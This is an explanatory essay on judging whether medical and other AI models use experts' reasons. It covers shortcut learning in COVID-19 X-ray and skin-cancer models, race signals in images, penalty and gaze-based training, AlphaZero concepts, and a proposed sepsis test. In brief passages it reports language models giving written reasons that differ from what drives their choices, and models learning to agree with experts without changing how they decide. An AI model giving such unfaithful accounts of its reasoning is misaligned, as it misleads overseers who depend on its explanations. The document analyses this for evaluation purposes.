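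An evaluator can't assume that a likelihood ratio measured in one place holds in another. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector at the NIH from confidence and heat-map plausibility. At the same confidence, more plausible maps there went with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to treat plausibility as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and the detector did worse than one that ignored the heat maps. Much of the reversal probably came from differences in the mix of findings at the two hospitals.

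Whether a heat map lies inside the chest is a crude test of plausibility, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's maps failed to favour the chest at all. Agreement about the exact location of a finding may be more informative. Among findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the convolutional network's most important pixel lay inside the outline for 54% of all findings and 69% of those it detected. The transformer's lay inside for 37% of all findings but only 15% of those it detected. This comparison can't be made for false alarms, because a radiologist can't outline a finding that isn't there.

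The heat map also showed only where in the image the evidence behind the model's answer was, so it could not independently confirm that answer. For the convolutional network, the values in the full map add up to the model's score for the finding, apart from a constant. When the evidence was wrong, it was usually still in the chest.

### Teaching a model what to ignore

If experts' reasons are good, a model trained to follow them should cope better when conditions change. Ross and colleagues developed an influential way to do this. Someone marks which inputs are irrelevant in each training example, and the training procedure penalises the model for responding to them:

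L = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (Aₙₔ × gₙₔ)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The model learns by minimizing L. Aₙₔ is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. gₙₔ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that input. The last term penalizes large internal weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In one experiment, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant and the network was penalized for relying on them, its test accuracy was about 96%, the same as that of an ordinary network trained and tested on images without squares. In a second experiment, they added flower measurements to a cancer dataset.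 Removing those measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

The gain under changed conditions was large, but the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was. Their method also requires less from an expert than a full set of reasons, since the expert only has to name the factors that should *not* matter. This fits Harries's finding that doctors were fairly reliable about which factors they had not used.

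The penalty works just as well when it is misguided. In a toy dataset, a rule about the corners of an image and a rule about its top row both gave the right answer. Networks always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues penalised the corners. The networks then switched to the top-row rule, even though nothing was wrong with the corner rule. Data may not reveal such a mistake, because a validation set, which developers use to choose settings, often contains the same shortcut as the training set. Ross and colleagues therefore advise against using validation accuracy to set the strength of the penalty.

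They also tried the method without experts. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first had used most. On the digits with grey squares, one round restored normal accuracy. The benefit in that case came from dropping the shortcut, and having a person identify it was only one way to do that. Someone still has to decide which of the resulting models to keep.

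Later studies suggest the same for known shortcuts. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained with the correct reasons on data full of spurious features did best on clean test data, across three datasets and several dataset sizes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a model, including a later relative of Ross's penalty, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method added altered copies of training examples to break the link between the shortcut and the answer.

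But most of the methods needed labels marking which examples contain the shortcut, so they work best for someone who already knows what is wrong. An automatic tool for finding those examples worked poorly when exceptions were rare. Because the validation data had so few exceptions, Delzer and Bender also found it hard to tell which version of a model was best.

### Teaching a model where to look

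Training a model to look where people look doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. The results are less consistent.

In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of five radiologists and three trainees as they repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays. They blacked out the regions a reader had not looked at, trained models on the masked images, and then retrained only the last part of each model on the originals. They tested 910 models on rating the severity of lung disease.

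On X-rays from the readers' own health system, models trained on the gaze of three or more readers beat the baseline by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each severity class equal weight. On one outside dataset, the same models improved AUC by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On another, none of them differed significantly from the baseline, and models trained on a single reader's gaze were 1.4 points worse on average. The radiologist whose gaze helped most on the health system's own X-rays ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets.

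Even the gains may not be due to gaze. Training updated only the last part of each baseline model, while the gaze models began with a stage that updated the whole network. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of gaze. None of the 910 models was trained on random or shuffled masks, a comparison that would have shown whether it mattered where the radiologists had looked.

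Two studies of ordinary people's gaze are more favourable. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained models on video from head-mounted cameras and tested them on a different collection without further training. For most of the designs tested, models that had learned from gaze kept an advantage of 7–9% in predicting what would happen next and 5–6% in recognising activities. The paper treats this comparison mainly as a sanity check. In *GazeAct* (2026), gaze improved robot-control models in a simulator with new objects and layouts. However, the researchers had recorded new gaze data for the simulator, so this shows that the training method works in a second setting, not that a trained model works in a setting it wasn't trained on.

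In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer to attend to the places where people had looked in photographs. As a control, which the radiology study lacked, Knights trained a second copy on the same gaze maps shuffled between images. The first copy resembled people more than either the original model or the control did on all five measures of similarity. It also developed a human-like preference for small objects over large ones.

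The model's accuracy did not change. The evidence favoured no difference from the original by factors of 222 on ordinary photographs, 243 on photographs with added noise or fog, and 89 on a set of objects in unusual settings. Knights presents this as good news, since the model became more human-like without losing accuracy. For an evaluator, it means that agreement rose substantially while performance under changed conditions stayed the same. The same procedure failed on a convolutional network, which became less human-like and lost almost 12 percentage points of accuracy.

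### Why trained agreement is weaker evidence

Training a model to agree with experts can make it sounder while making its agreement score less informative. Suppose that 80% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones would have agreed with the experts before such training. If training raises those rates to 95% and 80%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.19, and a passing score raises a 0.6 probability that a model is sound only to 0.64.

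If good evidence shows that this kind of training removes shortcuts, the evaluator should start from a higher figure, perhaps 0.75. Agreement then raises it to 0.78. Nearly all of the increase from 0.6 comes from what the evaluator knows about the training, so also treating the high score as strong confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

An unsound model can learn to agree with experts in several ways. Ross's penalty acts on gradients, which can miss an input the model depends on, so a model could satisfy the penalty by becoming insensitive only to small changes in the shortcut while still relying on it. A language model trained on experts' written reasons can learn to write such reasons without changing how it reaches its answers.

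Selection has the same effect as training. Suppose a developer tries ten explanation methods on one model and reports the most expert-like result. If each method has a 20% chance of making an unsound model look right, and the methods err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a sound model, with an 80% chance each time, it is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.12, even though the model is the same. An evaluator who sees only the reported explanation can't tell whether it was the only one tried or the best of ten, and so needs to know how many methods the developer tried.

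## What it means when a model departs from experts' reasons

An agreement score falls whenever a model relies on something experts don't mention. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that a chest X-ray model relies on one corner of the image. The corner might contain a hospital's label, which reveals where the patient was but isn't evidence of disease. It might contain a faint sign of disease that radiologists have never noticed. Or it might reveal something about the patient, such as their race, that should not affect the decision. The score would be equally low in all three cases, but the evaluator would have to respond differently to each.

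| What the model relies on | Question to ask | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Does the factor stop predicting the outcome when conditions change? | Data from other places, and tests that alter the factor |
| A real signal that experts don't name | Does the factor keep predicting the outcome once known shortcuts are gone? | The same data and tests, with outcomes that don't depend on expert opinion |
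| A factor that a rule excludes | Would using the factor be wrong even if it predicted perfectly? | Law, professional ethics and the views of the people affected |

A factor can be a real signal and still be one that a rule excludes.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an image

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to find out what such models learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, medical or not, therefore separated patients with COVID-19 from patients without it.

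On new images from the same collections, the models had an AUC of 0.99. On images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it was 0.76, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Models trained on the Spanish images did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first collections. This drop surprised the researchers, because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

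The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Harder Spanish cases could otherwise have explained the drop, because X-rays in publications probably show unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs may have looked normal. The drop also remained with simpler models.

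Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In the positive image, the estimated odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to 79:1, so the model would still have classified the image as positive. Swapping random patches of the same size changed both estimates much less.

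Any radiologist would have objected to a diagnosis based on the style of a letter. Here the model's departure from experts' reasons was a sign of a real problem, and the intervention confirmed that the departure was not an artifact of the heat map.

A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. Networks trained on either collection could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, with AUCs above 0.94 on both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could do better than chance in both by recognising men. The correlation would be real, but a doctor already knows the patient's sex and wants to know what the lungs show. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

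### Five skin-cancer tools and two dermatologists

The letters were easy to judge because they have nothing to do with the body. Many departures are less clear, as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) showed in a later audit of five AI tools for skin cancer. The researchers trained another model to alter photographs of moles and similar marks until a tool's classification changed. For each photograph, they made one version that the tool classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists went through thousands of these images. Without knowing which version was which, they independently said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

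All five tools relied heavily on how dark the mark was, and most treated darkness as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Some also used the number of colours or a blue-white veil, both of which appear in the dermatological literature. But the tools also responded to the skin around the mark, including its texture, hair and brown spots, and to how pink the whole image was.

The pinkness is almost certainly a shortcut, since it depends on the lighting and the camera. The researchers confirmed its influence by changing the colour of 20,260 images. Making an image pinker shifted the output of one tool, DeepDerm, towards benign and that of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, so at least one of them must have been using pinkness incorrectly.

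Brown spots are harder to classify. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, but they can indicate age or long exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor. Hair can indicate where on the body the mark is. A tool that uses such clues may be using them as a crude substitute for the patient's history, which a dermatologist would get by asking. Whether that is useful depends on whether the clues still work on other patients, and whether someone later combines the tool's result with the same history, which would count it twice.

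Scanoma agreed most often with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other tools were more accurate. Low agreement was a better guide to accuracy than high agreement. ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less than chance would predict on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and it was also the least accurate tool on them. Its training data included no such images.

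The tools sometimes made mistakes for good reasons, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a tool's reasoning was bad. Scanoma called one benign mark malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons.

### What experts are good at ruling out

These cases suggest that evaluators could ask less of experts. A radiologist may not know how much weight to give a shadow in the lower lung, but can say with confidence that the style of a letter on the X-ray doesn't matter. If experts are more reliable about what can't matter than about how much everything else does, evaluators should ask them what to exclude rather than how to weight each feature.

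There is some evidence for this. Harries's doctors were more reliable about which factors they had not used than about which they had, and experiments by Ross and colleagues showed that a list of irrelevant inputs can be enough to make a model drop a shortcut. We should also expect it, because ruling out a factor takes less knowledge than weighting one. A radiologist can rule out the letter just by knowing that a technician put it there, but a physician who wants to give fever the right weight would have to know how its effect compares with that of every other sign, over many patients. Excluding a factor also gives a sharper prediction, because changing that factor should leave the model's answer unchanged.

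But "this doesn't matter" can mean several things, and experts are not equally good at all of them:

- **"It didn't influence me."** This is a self-report, with the usual weaknesses, as the shoppers who denied any effect of position showed.
- **"It can't tell you anything about the patient."** This is a claim about the world, so introspection doesn't come into it. It is very reliable for a technician's letter, but experts have been badly wrong about what an image of the body can reveal.
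- **"It shouldn't count."** This is a rule, and data can't refute it.

Experts can also fail to rule out a shortcut because it looks like good medicine. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A radiologist who sees a drain is right to infer that the lung has collapsed. But a model that relies on drains will do worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains. Including an antibiotic order in the T-FIX sepsis criteria is the same kind of mistake.

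Experts can only rule out factors they think of. The dermatologists noticed the pink tint because they were comparing two versions of the same photograph. Someone listing irrelevant factors beforehand would probably not have included it.

None of these studies directly compared experts' exclusions with their weightings, so it is plausible but unproven that exclusions are more trustworthy. An exclusion deserves the most trust when the expert can explain how the factor got into the data, and much less when the expert's only reason is that they have never seen anything useful there.

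### Reading sex from a photograph of the eye

Experts had looked at the back of the eye for a long time without seeing everything in it. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained models on retinal photographs of 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease.

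The models could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. They estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years in the British group, compared with 7.1 years from always guessing the average age. They were much less accurate at detecting smoking, with an AUC of 0.71. Poplin and colleagues say that nobody had previously thought these factors were present or measurable in such images.

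The patients' records, rather than an ophthalmologist's list of reasons, could settle whether the signal for sex was real, because each patient's sex was recorded independently of what anyone sees in the eye. The training and test data came from the same two sources, so this was not a test at a new hospital. But each source contained plenty of men and women, so recognising the source would not have revealed a patient's sex, whereas in the X-ray collections it revealed COVID-19 status.

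It is less certain which parts of the images the models used. Ophthalmologists examined heat maps for 100 images without knowing what each model predicted, and found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But Poplin and colleagues made the heat maps with smaller, less accurate models that they trained separately. The maps may therefore show where the images contain information about sex, but they don't explain the predictions of the models that reached 0.97.

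The team also trained a model to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, but the test group had only 150 such events, so both figures are uncertain. Risk calculators already use age, sex and smoking, and a model that estimates risk from the eye may work partly by recognising these factors. If so, the reasons for its estimates would be familiar to experts, even though detecting these factors from the eye is new to them.

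Interpretability can sometimes identify a signal that a model uses but no one had named. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which they described as a new class of marker for the disease. Other laboratories can measure fragment lengths without the model, so they can test the marker on new patients without trusting the explanation of the model that led to it.

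### Recognising race from an X-ray

Radiologists commonly assume that they can't identify a patient's race from a scan, and that race makes no difference to most imaging tasks. To test the first assumption, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), and tested many of them on images from other hospitals. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

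The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation and could not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at best. Combining age, sex, disease and body size gave about 0.65. Models using the images still had an AUC of around 0.95 after the brightest parts, where bone shows, were removed. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that models still recognised race in images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

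*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found a different result in heart ultrasound videos. Models predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well. The models seemed to predict race by recognising other characteristics that differ between groups. So the signal in X-rays may be a stable one nobody has identified, or a combination of indirect clues that happens to be common across US hospitals. Race is a social category, and the researchers treat it as one, so any trace of it in an image must come from something else associated with it.

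A diagnostic model can contain information about a patient's race without using it. Banerjee and colleagues took a model they had trained only to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers conclude that such models are likely to use race-related cues in their decisions, but their test is a probe, which shows only that the information is available.

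The possibility that a model misclassifies Black patients because it recognises their race is still alarming, because a radiologist looking at the same scan would see nothing that revealed the reason. A heat map would not help much either, since the signal is spread over the whole image and would probably overlap with the lungs or the heart. Such a model could score well on agreement with radiologists' outlines.

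Written explanations have the same weakness. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A model could therefore truthfully cite only vital signs, each a permissible factor, and still be responding to a pattern among them that indicates race, which is not permissible.

### When a real signal is wrong to use

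A signal may keep predicting the recorded outcome because the same injustice occurs everywhere. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors miss half the cases in the second group. The records will show rates of 20% and 10%. A model that can tell the groups apart will match the records better by giving patients in the second group lower estimates. It will also appear accurate at a new hospital where doctors miss the same cases, and those cases will still be missed. This is a failure of reliability as well as fairness, but nobody can detect it with data that contain the same error.

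Something like this may already happen. Gichoya and colleagues cite research in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. Gichoya and colleagues don't show that the models made these errors by recognising race or sex.

In other cases the signal is accurate, and the only objection is to using it. An employer who screened pilots' eyesight with retinal photographs would also be collecting good evidence of each applicant's sex. If men had stayed in the job longer in the past, a model trained to predict from these photographs who stays could favour men. Even if its predictions were correct on average, it would be unfair to reject a woman because of them. The same signal would be unobjectionable in a model of heart disease, because doctors already take sex into account when they estimate a patient's risk. An evaluator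 therefore has to judge whether a factor is permissible separately for each type of decision.

It is hard to keep a model from using such a signal when nobody knows where it is. Banerjee and colleagues could stop models from recognizing race only by degrading the images until they were probably useless for diagnosis. They recommend checking the results for racial bias and training models to produce equal outcomes, instead of trying to make the models blind to race.

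### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is the clearest case of a departure that improves on experts, because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

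AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern v that was at least as strong at every step of the better line:

minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activity at step t of the better and the worse line. Minimising the sum keeps v simple by pushing most of its entries to zero.

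This produced many patterns, most of them useless or familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing a given pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on others. This step removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then kept only patterns they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

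Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

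Schut and colleagues call this study, which had four players and few puzzles, a proof of concept. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, and the researchers used such a comparison when they trained the weaker version of the program. Another limitation is that a puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, although that is a reasonable standard when the program is stronger than any human.

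In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six together, and teachers warn against such exchanges. A grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept as useful but "not natural".

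*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's internal activity, though it had never seen a human game. The overlap with human concepts can also vary within a model. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another model of grandmaster strength. Concepts such as control of the centre were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. An evaluator who examined only the early layers would have found a much closer match to human concepts than one who examined the deeper layers.

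### Why equally accurate models can use different factors

There are many ways to get the same answers, which makes it less surprising when a model departs from experts' reasons. Suppose two signs of a disease are both present or both absent in 98% of patients. One model relies only on the first sign, and another only on the second. They will give the same answer for 98% of patients, so their accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points, and training does little to favor either model. At a hospital where the signs match in only 70% of patients, the models' accuracy could differ by up to 30 points.

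Real images contain thousands of overlapping clues, so chance can decide which ones a model learns. For example, the three smile detectors that Bang and colleagues trained on the same balanced photographs were almost equally accurate but relied on different parts of the face. Physics World, in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, quotes DeGrave as saying that randomness in training can produce "a whole range of models" from a single set of instructions, so his team audited hundreds of models.

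This weakens the case for treating any single list of factors as the right one. Physicians who learned from different patients may also rely on different signs that usually occur together, and they could all be right.

Rules against using certain factors are easier to follow if many models are about equally accurate. Some of those models may not use the impermissible factor, and a developer who looks for one may lose little or no accuracy. A developer can't defend using such a factor just by pointing out that the model is accurate. They would have to show that they searched for an alternative and that it was substantially worse.

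### Rules that bind and rules that only advise

AlphaZero's plan broke the rule against giving up a queen for lesser pieces and left White in the better position, but it followed the rule that a bishop moves diagonally. Experts would mention both rules if asked to explain chess. Evidence that something else works better can override the first, which is advice about how to win, but not the second, which defines what counts as playing chess.

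Experts' stated reasons also mix rules that serve accuracy with rules that apply regardless of it. The radiologists in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues considered it malpractice to read a mammogram without looking at the patient's earlier images, presumably because comparison makes the reading more accurate. If a model detected cancer just as well from the latest images alone, in every group of patients, there would be little reason to hold it to that rule. But a magistrate may not refuse bail for reasons outside the law, even if those reasons predict absconding.

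An evaluator can tell whether a rule is a claim about what works or a standard by asking whether experts would drop it if breaking it improved the results. If they would, it is a claim about what works, and the evaluator can test it against outcomes. Otherwise it is a standard, and a model that breaks it is at fault even if its answers are accurate.

Experts' stated reasons can serve as a standard for a model even if the experts don't follow them. Dhami's magistrates named only lawful reasons, which may not have described their actual decisions well but did describe how they were supposed to decide. If a model learned to use an unlawful factor from those decisions, its departure from the stated reasons would be a fault in the model and also a reason to look into the magistrates.

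Evaluators should ask experts questions such as "Would you defend this decision in public if it had depended on the defendant's neighbourhood?" Unlike "Which factors did you use?", this question doesn't require introspection. Experts have no special authority over the answer, though, because a rule about bail or medical care also affects defendants and patients, and professions sometimes defend rules that mainly benefit themselves.

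### Is AI held to a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that it may seem unfair to demand full explanations from a machine if experts can't fully explain their own decisions. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and worry that some proposals for regulating AI hold it to a higher standard than anyone applies to people. People justify what they do by talking about beliefs, aims and reasons, not neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained in a similar way, rather than by describing the system's inner workings.

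In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard of transparency, arguing that algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. They apply their argument to automated transport, among other things.

The X-ray studies give another reason to treat models and experts differently. When a radiologist says that a shadow in the left lung suggests COVID-19, nobody needs to check whether the diagnosis depended on the style of a letter in the corner of the image. Listeners know roughly how people see and what radiologists learn, so they can infer much of what the explanation leaves out. They can't make the same inferences about a model, so an explanation of the same length tells them less. A model may also make the same mistake at every hospital that installs it, while a radiologist's quirks affect only that radiologist's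 patients.

People also seem to report their reasons more accurately than the famous experiments suggest. The doctors in Harries's study were far from fully transparent, but the weights they stated matched the ones they used fairly well. But researchers can change one fact in a case and rerun a model thousands of times, which they can't do with a doctor. In that respect, a model is easier to examine than a person, and a stricter standard is easier to meet.

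Peters (2023), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, makes a different objection to equal treatment. People who give a reason often feel bound by it afterwards. If a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, her colleagues can hold her to that reason, and she is likely to pay more attention to experience next time, partly to avoid looking inconsistent or dishonest. Even if her explanation was a confabulation when she gave it, it may become a fair guide to her later decisions. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this effect and may mislead people who expect it from anyone who gives reasons.

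Experimental evidence supports the idea that invented reasons can shape later choices. In a follow-up to the choice-blindness experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces. Those who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to prefer the face they had originally rejected.

Harries's data are less encouraging. The doctors' stated weights were no closer to the weights they used ten months later than to those they had used just before stating them. Stating their reasons had evidently not made their later judgements more consistent with those reasons. But the doctors had only filled in a rating scale for a researcher, and nobody was going to hold them to their answers. Peters's argument applies best where people give reasons to someone who can object, such as a court, a patient or a colleague.

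His claim about AI clearly holds for a heat map, which has no effect on the model's next prediction. It is less clear for language models, because a reason the model wrote earlier in a conversation is part of the text it works from and can influence what it does next. That influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the developer stores the reason and supplies it again or trains the model to act on it. A hospital that wants a model's stated reasons to work like a colleague's commitments would therefore have to arrange for that itself, then check with new cases that the model's decisions had changed as well as its wording.

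## Tests that rely less on experts' introspection

New cases can test experts as well as models. To find out whether a sepsis model weighs the evidence as physicians do, an evaluator can give both the same patients, compare their judgements, and also check the physicians' own account of their reasons. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) did part of this. In 50 clinical dilemmas, 25 US physicians and 12 language models chose between two defensible recommendations. The researchers then used the same method for both groups to estimate how much weight each physician and model gave to values such as the patient's autonomy and the avoidance of harm. A full test would also collect stated weights and check everything against outcomes.

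### A test for sepsis risk

Such a test could have seven steps:

1. The evaluator fixes a question, such as how likely a patient is to develop sepsis in the next 24 hours, and writes about 130 invented patients. Ten or so factors vary independently. They include one that ought not to matter, such as the order in which the chart lists the findings, and one tempting shortcut, such as an antibiotic order. Thirty patients appear twice.
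2. Physicians rate each patient's risk from 0 to 100, without knowing that they will have to explain themselves later. Morris and colleagues kept this from their participants too. The repeated patients show how consistent each physician is, and a regression gives the used weights.
3. Straight afterwards, the physicians describe in their own words how they judged, and only then state a weight and a direction for each factor. If they saw the list first, it would suggest answers.
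4. Other physicians, who know the factors but haven't seen the ratings, guess their colleagues' weights. These observers need the same training. Lay people would do worse simply because they don't know medicine, which would make the first group look more self-aware than it is.
5. The model rates the same patients, and the same regression gives its weights. A language model can answer differently each time, so it should see each case repeatedly. Chandak and colleagues queried each model ten times per case.
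6. The evaluator applies the stated, used, guessed and model weights to the records of real patients and checks how well each set predicts who developed sepsis.
7. The evaluator repeats the sixth step with records from another hospital or a later year.

Real records are necessary because they show which patients developed sepsis, whereas invented patients have no outcomes to check. Harries faced the same problem in studying heart disease, and compared the doctors' risk judgements with a coronary risk calculator's estimates for the same invented patients, a test that is only as reliable as the calculator.

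The model should also make its own predictions for the real patients. If those predictions are much better than the ones calculated from its ten weights, the model is using something that isn't on the list, or combining the factors in a way the regression misses. If the advantage disappears at the second hospital, the unlisted factor was probably a shortcut.

Only records from before clinicians began to act should count. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters. Excluding predictions made after the first order for a lactate test lowered the model's AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but excluding those made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference.

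The model also has to stay the same between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same version at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. But each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the factors learned at one would have worked at another.

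### Reading the results

Measurement error limits how closely any two sets of weights can match. Suppose a physician's used weights from two separate sets of cases correlate 0.64. If the physician judged the same way both times, even a perfect self-report would correlate only about √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. A model that correlates 0.72 with them has therefore come close to the maximum. With that allowance, these are some possible results:

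| The model's weights match | Predictions for real patients | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and used weights | Good at both hospitals | The model weighs the listed factors much as these physicians do, and this works |
| Stated and used weights | Poor at both | The physicians and the model share a mistake, or the list lacks something important |
| Stated weights only | Better or worse than with the used weights | The model follows the physicians' account, not their practice, and the outcomes show which is the better guide |
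| Used weights only | Good at both | The model has learned something physicians do but don't say, which may be tacit knowledge or a factor they shouldn't use |
| Neither | Good at the first hospital only | The model probably relies on a shortcut |
| Neither | Good at both | The model probably relies on a real signal, and the evaluator still has to ask whether it is permissible |

The observers' guesses matter most in the third row. If the guesses also match the stated weights, the physicians, the observers and the model are probably all repeating the same textbook account, and the model's agreement is not evidence of how these physicians work.

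The same data can test the model's explanations. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the attributes of hotels, estimated how much each one influenced several language models' choices, and compared the results with the reasons the models gave. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, so the explanations were broadly right. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons, much as shoppers failed to mention the position of the stockings. One model cited the brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence across the models.

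### Thinking aloud and choosing between patients

The test depends on a good list of factors, and physicians who think aloud can help write it. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians thought aloud while reviewing the simulated records of two patients, one a clear case of sepsis and one more doubtful. Thinking aloud may change the judgement, as it did for Russo's students. An evaluator can check this by having physicians judge half the cases aloud and half in silence, then comparing the two sets of used weights.

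Such sessions can also show which decisions are worth testing. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said that guidelines largely dictate when to start antibiotics, whereas the amount of fluid to give varies from one clinician to another. When guidelines dictate a decision, the weights experts say they give each factor may match the weights they actually use only because everyone follows the same protocol.

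Another design asks physicians to choose between two patients. *Understanding healthcare provider preferences for ordering respiratory cultures* notes that people who have to rate a single attribute often reply "it depends". A choice forces them to trade one factor against another. The usual model is:

log-odds of choosing patient A = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ)

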